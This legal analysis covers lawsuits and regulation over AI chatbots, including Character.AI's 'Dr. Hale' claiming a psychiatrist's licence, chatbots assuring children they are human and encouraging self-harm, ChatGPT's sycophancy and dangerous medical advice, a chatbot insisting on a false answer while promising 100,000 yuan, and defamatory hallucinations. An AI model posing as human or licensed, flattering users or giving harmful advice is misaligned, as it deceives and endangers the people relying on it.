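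Character.AI would not discuss the case itself. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. The company also said that every chat carries prominent disclaimers telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice.

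The words "You are her patient" help the company because they read like the opening of a role-play, and an actor who plays a doctor on television isn't practicing medicine. But unlike a television doctor, the chatbot offered to assess the user's depression and gave a license number for the user's home state.

The state's Shapiro Administration asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would bind the company while the case continued. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The company's bankruptcy shouldn't stop the case, because federal law generally lets governments keep enforcing safety and consumer laws against a bankrupt company. However, they can't collect money from it outside the bankruptcy.

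A new owner is a bigger complication. On 14 October 2026, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states want any buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or attorneys, and to stop misleading people about safety and about whether characters are human. The states tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy. They point out that the company's safety changes are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

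According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), forty-two attorneys general then tried to stop the auction of users' chats, including those from the minors' accounts. After the auction, the company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. It can keep that promise only if it knows which users are under 18, and the states think it probably recorded many minors as adults.

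### Bans on AI therapy

Some legislatures have banned AI therapy chatbots without waiting for a court to decide whether a chatbot can practice medicine. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Nevada's 2025 law is close to a ban on deception. A company may not represent that its AI system can provide professional mental health care, or program the system to claim this, and each violation can cost up to $15,000. Illinois went further the same year by forbidding anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Fines run up to $10,000. The Illinois law exempts peer support, and also self-help material that isn't presented as therapy.

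A company can avoid much of this by calling its product a companion or a wellness coach, even if the conversations stay the same. That would be harder with Dr. Hale, whose description calls him a psychiatrist. California has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026, that bars AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a health care license. The rule would cover Dr. Hale but not a program openly presented as self-help. That seems the better design for now, since programs such as Therabot have shown some benefit in trials and don't need to claim medical credentials.

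### Kentucky's claims against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, had signed the attorneys general's warning letter a month earlier. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mainly about what the company told the public. It alleges that Character Technologies marketed the app as harmless entertainment and called children's safety a "top priority," while the app lacked parental controls, adequate filters and effective age checks.

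According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state also says the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real. This allegation involves both kinds of deception, because the chatbot misleads a child by claiming to be human and the company's silence about such claims misleads parents who are deciding whether to allow the app.

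Kentucky also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and quoted Shazeer's interviews against them. In one he called the product "really an experimental science," and in another he recalled wanting to "launch as fast as we can." Founders of new companies often talk this way, and neither remark proves the product was dangerous, but both are hard to reconcile with a promise that safety came first.

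In October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted version with examples from 2025. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports that one chatbot allegedly insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. It isn't clear how these chats came about. If investigators produced them by trying many prompts, they show that the app could write such things but not that it often did. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help center to report that a chatbot had told them to throw themselves off a bridge. This email is more useful to the state because it gave the company notice of at least one such reply.

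The company has said that it prioritizes its users' safety, and it removed open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Kentucky says children can get around this restriction by entering a false birthdate. The state is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the profits from the alleged violations. No one has reported a judgment.

### The suits over ChatGPT's safety

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and the first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." The central allegation, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks to minors and other users. The alleged risks include self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive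 decline. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes a passage that calls ChatGPT "a tool that feigns human compassion" to collect children's data.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state brought ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Fraud is the hardest of these to prove, because the state must show that OpenAI knew its statements were false or did not care whether they were true. The deceptive practices claim does not require that proof, but Florida can obtain penalties of up to $10,000 per violation only if the company knew or should have known that the practice was deceptive. The state also seeks damages, an injunction and OpenAI's profits from the conduct.

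As with Oregon's chatbot law, the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. A misleading web page might count once, for at most $10,000, or once for each of 100,000 Floridians who signed up after reading it, for up to $1 billion.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI. The states share lawyers and much of the text, but each sued in its own courts, so nine state courts could reach different answers to the same questions. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They describe its age ratings for the app, its nonprofit origins and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research as parts of a façade. They also allege that OpenAI falsely presents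 ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, citing bad tax advice among their examples. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states cite sycophancy and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's published account of the 2025 GPT-4o update doesn't support a plan that deliberate, since it describes sycophancy as a side effect that the company failed to test for. But the states may not need to prove such a plan. Telling the public that ChatGPT is trustworthy, while knowing that it tends to agree with people who are wrong, could be a false statement about the product, even though a flattering reply in itself is not.

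State consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek court orders, civil penalties and refunds. Iowa's maximum civil penalty is $40,000 per violation. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits against OpenAI follow an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. The settlement explains why the states find this approach attractive, but it involved a social media company and is not evidence about ChatGPT.

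OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. The claim to lead the industry doesn't fully answer the allegation, because a chatbot could be safer than its rivals and still less safe than its maker claimed.

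OpenAI's best defense may be that words like "safe" and "reliable" are too vague to be false. American law allows puffery, general boasting that no reasonable buyer would take as a factual promise. This defense is weaker when a company advertises a specific number. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. "Safe for teenagers" is more specific than a general boast but less specific than a number, and the states' case is stronger if OpenAI supported the phrase with specific claims about what its safeguards do. None of the nine courts appears to have ruled on this yet.

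### The FTC's inquiry into companions

The FTC wrote the test, but the states have been more active in using it against chatbot companies. One reason is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main way of getting refunds for consumers. Users can't sue under the FTC's statute, so someone like Ruth would have to use state law.

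In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The agency issued the orders under a power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It can publish a report or use the answers to start an investigation. More than a year later, it doesn't appear to have published any findings or brought a case as a result of the inquiry.

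Companies' answers to the FTC could still matter a good deal in the state suits. If a company told the agency that its tests had found a danger but told parents that the product was safe, a state would want both documents as evidence.

### Duties to say that it is an AI

Deception law applies after a company has misled someone. Disclosure laws are meant to prevent one false belief, that a chatbot is human, by requiring companies to tell users they are talking to a machine. These laws differ in when the duty arises.

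California's companion chatbot law requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. New York requires companion chatbots to give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, even if nobody is confused. Utah's general rule requires a business's chatbot to disclose that it is AI when a customer clearly asks. Utah's approach is the least intrusive, but it leaves out people who have doubts and never ask directly, and most participants in the British test didn't ask directly.

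Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems interact directly with people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, less than half the maximum for prohibited manipulation.

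The exception could cover many products. Someone who opens an app called an AI chatbot presumably knows what it is, so a company might argue that it doesn't have to notify her. The case is different if a character with a human name and photograph writes to a confused user on a messaging service, as "Big sis Billie" did with Thongbue Wongbandue. Under the act's preamble, companies should consider users who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them too. But Article 50 doesn't specify how long the notice must stay on the screen. A company might claim that it complied by showing one clear line at the start, even if later messages pushed it out of view.

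Article 50 also requires companies to disclose only one fact, that the user is dealing with an AI. If Ruth lived in Dublin and her app said on its first screen that Dr. Hale was an AI, the company would probably have met its duty, and Dr. Hale could then claim a medical license without breaching the article. A regulator would have to challenge that claim under the EU's older law on misleading commercial practices, which, like the American test, does not require proof of intent.

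## Who pays when a chatbot gets the facts wrong?

Fines and court orders don't usually repay people who acted on a chatbot's false answer, so anyone who wants to recover a loss normally has to bring their own claim. The chance of success depends on the type of loss. Claims have been easiest so far for customers who lost money because a business's own chatbot misinformed them. Claims for injuries and damaged reputations are harder, partly because older law on books and newspapers protects people who publish mistakes.

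### A refund from Air Canada

The best-known award came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline still refused a refund.

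Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

- Duty of care: Air Canada owed one because Moffatt was its customer.
- An untrue or misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- Carelessness: the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.
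- Loss: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity and described it as "a remarkable submission." He held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the case does not show whether well-drafted terms would have protected it.

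Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which he put at 650.88 Canadian dollars. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in his calculation, so the award seems to be $10 too low.)

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence. Rivers found the airline careless without hearing how the chatbot worked or was tested, which comes close to holding it liable just because the answer was wrong. The conversation also predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have followed a script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

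American courts may be less generous to passengers. In some states, people can recover a purely financial loss caused by careless information only if they had a special relationship with whoever gave it, such as a client has with an accountant. A passenger there might do better suing for breach of contract or under consumer law.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

Unlike an airline, the maker of a general assistant can't check every subject its users ask about. The Hangzhou Internet Court considered this in December 2025. It has not published the full judgment, but a law firm describes the reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

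A user named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right. It also said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise was not binding on anyone. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise of its own. It was not the company's agent either, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey such an offer. Rivers had also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate entity, but he concluded that its owner was responsible for its words. The difference seems reasonable, since Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares, while no sensible user would think a software company had decided to promise 100,000 yuan over a claim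 about a campus.

The court then chose negligence over strict product liability for three reasons. First, Chinese regulations describe generative AI as a service. Second, its output has no stable, standardized quality that anyone could inspect. Third, strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation. The second reason is not entirely convincing, because researchers do measure error rates, though no one can tell from a rate whether a particular answer will be right.

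Under the negligence standard, the company had to screen strictly for illegal and harmful content, tell users about the chatbot's limits, and use industry-standard accuracy measures. It did not have to guarantee that each answer was true. The court found the company had met these duties, partly because it displayed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen. Liang had also suffered no actual loss. Sixth Tone reports that users in such cases must prove both fault and harm.

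The court added that companies owe a higher duty in health care, psychological counseling and emotional companionship. Dr. Hale offers all three, so Ruth would have a better chance than Liang under the same rule. The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped Liang, because they do not cover purely financial losses.

### The pastor and the recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over medical advice from GPT-4o. No court has tested the following allegations from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026).

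Winters had digestive and prostate conditions and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh sometimes went numb, and it advised him to see a healthcare provider. Over the following months he uploaded lab results and X-rays. As the conversations grew longer, ChatGPT reminded him less often to see a doctor. It drew up a treatment plan and told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.

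In the summer of 2025 Winters was having dizzy spells. ChatGPT advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving much, and said his condition would not be serious until he'd had at least eight to ten more episodes. About two weeks later he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous." Within hours, on 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them.

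MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the case as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, since the family of a man who died of an overdose had already sued over ChatGPT's drug advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

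Unlike the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning, Winters's lawyers have their client's conversations with ChatGPT. They still have to prove that without ChatGPT's advice, he would have moved around more or gone to a hospital. The complaint says his relatives urged him to get medical care, so OpenAI can argue that he ignored good advice from people who knew him. Winters can respond that he did so because of ChatGPT.

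One of his claims relies on a rule called negligence per se. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the injured person belongs to the group it protects. The defendant then has to prove that it took due care.

Winters relies on two statutes. California's ban on AI products that falsely imply a health care license took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, so that part of the claim looks weak. The older ban on practicing medicine without a license raises the same question as Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, which is whether a company practices medicine through its chatbot. Pennsylvania can cite an explicit claim to a license, while Winters relies more on ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history.

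### Mushrooms, horseradish and flight charts

The complaint also calls ChatGPT a defective product, but courts have long been reluctant to apply that label to information. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that product liability law covered the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021. A newspaper column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction.

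Judges worry that authors and publishers would stop offering useful information if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. But American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them more like a compass than a book. The court in the mushroom case accepted those rulings and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War is using it like an encyclopedia, while someone who enters her age, weight and medication and gets back a dose is using it more like a chart. Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* does not settle the matter, because a wrong dose looks like an idea within the app, but a company's failure to check doses before the app displays them looks like a design choice.

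The classification matters because product liability brings a large body of law that some people call "highly punitive," according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, compares ChatGPT to a physician and says a human who gave this advice would be guilty of malpractice. The comparison is persuasive, but malpractice is a form of negligence, and doctors are not strictly liable when a treatment fails. If the comparison is right, it supports judging OpenAI by a standard of reasonable care.

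### When the victim is not the user

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. When a chatbot defames someone, that person is usually not the user, so he never agreed to the app's terms and may not know who has read the answer. Under American law, he generally has to prove that the statement was false and damaging, that it reached someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

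Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a foundation. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) reviews them.

First, the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen its warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program that it knew would make errors. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, and that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.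 He did not meet the higher standard of actual malice either. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. The ruling's first ground in particular depends on an unusually skeptical reader.

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (2025), a solar contractor sued Google in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Wolf River therefore alleges two things that Walters lacked: readers who believed the statement and financial losses as a result. It still has to prove that Google was at fault.

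### Whose mind counts when nobody wrote the words?

Google's AI answers reach users without anyone at the company reading them first, whereas a newspaper editor can review an accusation before printing it. This problem arises in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a case in the Delaware Superior Court. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products falsely accused him of crimes including rape and a shooting. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

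Starbuck and Google agreed to treat Starbuck as a public figure at this stage, so he must show actual malice. Judge Adams wrote that he must eventually show it in the people at Google who were responsible for the publication. His most promising evidence is two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 statements in the lawsuit appeared. If the people responsible knew about the false claims and could have stopped them but did nothing, a jury might find that they acted recklessly.

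A company that receives a letter about one false statement doesn't necessarily know about the next one, because its model can generate an accusation of a different crime the following day. The judge, who had not seen the letters, assumed that they might identify the same statements. However, a company that has received several complaints about false statements concerning one person could check or block accusations against him. Before any complaint, a public figure would find it very hard to prove that anybody knew about a false statement.

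Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he called a habitual liar. Judge Adams let him rely on both admissions for now, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, not probable. The admissions are poor evidence because chatbots often make false claims about themselves, and Starbuck will need Google's own records to prove either point.

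A private person like Ruth could focus on negligence instead. If an app generated a claim that she had stolen from her late husband's employer, she could argue that a careful company would have required a source before its chatbot generated a criminal accusation against a named person. She would need an expert to explain what other developers do, because Walters lost partly for lack of such evidence.

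### The Munich ruling

In Germany, it is simpler to order a company to stop repeating a falsehood than to make it pay, because an injunction does not require fault. In LG München I (2026), a regional court decided a case that a publisher and a related company brought over an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its links. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam," the summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies.

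A search engine in Germany usually has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious legal violation, because it only helps people find other people's pages. The court held on 28 May that this rule did not fit the overview, which was Google's own statement. The AI had generated new text containing claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google also controlled the algorithms and could have checked the overview against its sources. Under the usual rule, the publisher would have had nobody to sue over falsehoods that were not obvious, since the linked websites had not made the claims. Because the overview was Google's own statement, the court also denied Google the EU's legal protection for services that host other people's content.

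The injunction carries a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. It does not compensate the publisher, who would generally have to prove fault to get compensation under German law. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

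### Accuracy as a duty under data protection law

Defamation law would probably not help the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, because nobody else is known to have read the reply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors without delay, even if no third party has seen them. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint about the reply with Norway's data protection authority.

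Authorities can order a company to fix the problem and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A person can also claim compensation, including for distress, but has to prove real damage. The law then presumes the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise, which is more favorable to the claimant than ordinary negligence law.

The duty of accuracy is easier to apply to databases than to language models. A bank can correct a customer's date of birth in one record, but a model has no such record and generates the date afresh each time. Its developer may only be able to block answers about that person, including true ones, or have the model look the facts up. Developers can argue that no reasonable step would remove every error. A European Data Protection Board taskforce wrote in 2024 that warning users about errors was useful for transparency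 but did not satisfy the duty.

The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. It could apply if Dr. Hale falsely claimed that Ruth had a drinking problem, but not if Dr. Hale misstated the maximum dose of her tablets.

### Consumer law and hallucinations

Consumer law more often targets what a company says about accuracy than an individual wrong answer. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings, and did not require the company to make its answers more accurate.

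Winters also claims that OpenAI violated a consumer protection law, California's Unfair Competition Law, by presenting GPT-4o as safe and leading users to think it was qualified to give medical advice. Private plaintiffs can use that law to obtain refunds and court orders, but not compensation for an injury. They must also have lost money or property, and Winters argues that he did because he gave up valuable personal data to use ChatGPT. Even if a court accepts this, the claim would not cover his hospital bills.

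### "This chatbot can make mistakes"

Most chatbots carry a warning that their answers may be wrong. This warning can help a company show that it took reasonable care, or that the user should not have relied on the answer, but how much it helps depends on the loss.

The warning is a fairly strong defense for general assistants when the loss is financial. The Hangzhou court counted the notices in the company's favor, and an applicant can easily check a campus on the university's website. The defense is weaker for a business's own chatbot. Someone who asks an airline about its fares has good reason to trust the answer, and Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A prominent warning beside the chatbot's answer might have changed his view, but Air Canada did not point to one.

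A general warning is a less convincing defense when someone suffers bodily injury. The Hangzhou court said that companies should give specific, conspicuous warnings at the right moment when someone asks about personal safety. Winters alleges that ChatGPT's reminders became rarer as its advice became more detailed. Many American courts also hold that a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the company could feasibly have made it safer. Ruth could not learn from small print under "four tablets a night" that the number was wrong, but an automatic dose check could have stopped the answer from appearing.

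The disclaimer defense is strangest in defamation cases, because the reader sees the warning while someone else suffers the harm. The Georgia court accepted the defense, but on evidence about one well-informed reader. Judge Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of their wording and which users saw them. Goldman points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit would no longer be viable.

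The Munich court rejected a similar argument, that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. German law holds newspapers liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. That seems right, since a company can't easily promote its chatbot as a quick way to get answers and then argue that no reasonable person would believe those answers.

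### Reasonable care or strict liability?

The choice between the two standards affects who pays for errors that a careful company could not have prevented at reasonable cost. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines injure 50 people a year, with an average loss of $40,000 each. Automatic dose checks would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 30 of the injuries. Having pharmacists review every answer would cost another $3 million a year and prevent the other 20.

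Under negligence, the company pays for injuries that a reasonable precaution would have prevented. The automatic check is a reasonable precaution because it costs $500,000 and prevents $1.2 million in losses. The pharmacists are not a reasonable precaution because they cost $3 million and prevent only $800,000 in losses. Under the simplest form of strict liability, the company pays for every injury.

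| Precautions | Injuries | Company's total cost under negligence | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| Automatic check | 20 | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Automatic check and pharmacists | 0 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

The automatic check is the cheapest option for the company under both rules. But under negligence, the remaining 20 people bear their $800,000 in losses themselves, while under strict liability, the company bears those losses and can spread the cost among its users.

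Strict liability also means injured people don't have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which is difficult when companies keep their methods secret. Goldman warns that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it in a negligence case. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, because they have to pay for every injury.

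The main argument for a negligence standard is that wrong answers come from the same product as useful ones. A company that had to pay for every harmful error but earned little from each person it helped might refuse all medical questions, including those from people who cannot afford a doctor. The Georgia court suggested that Walters's approach would make it impossible to operate a language model at all. This seems exaggerated, since manufacturers routinely insure against strict liability, but the cost could be large for a free product with over a billion users.

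Strict liability and negligence are closer in practice than their names suggest. Even under strict liability, many courts judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible, much as they would in a negligence case. Some rules fall between the two, such as the Hangzhou court's higher duty for health and companionship, or the GDPR's presumption of fault. A higher duty makes sense for answers about medicines, because a wrong dose can do far more damage than a wrong campus address, and companies can check doses against reliable sources.

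Ruth could probably win under either standard if such a check would have caught the dosage error at little cost. Strict liability would matter more to a user whose chatbot had passed every reasonable check but still gave her the wrong number.
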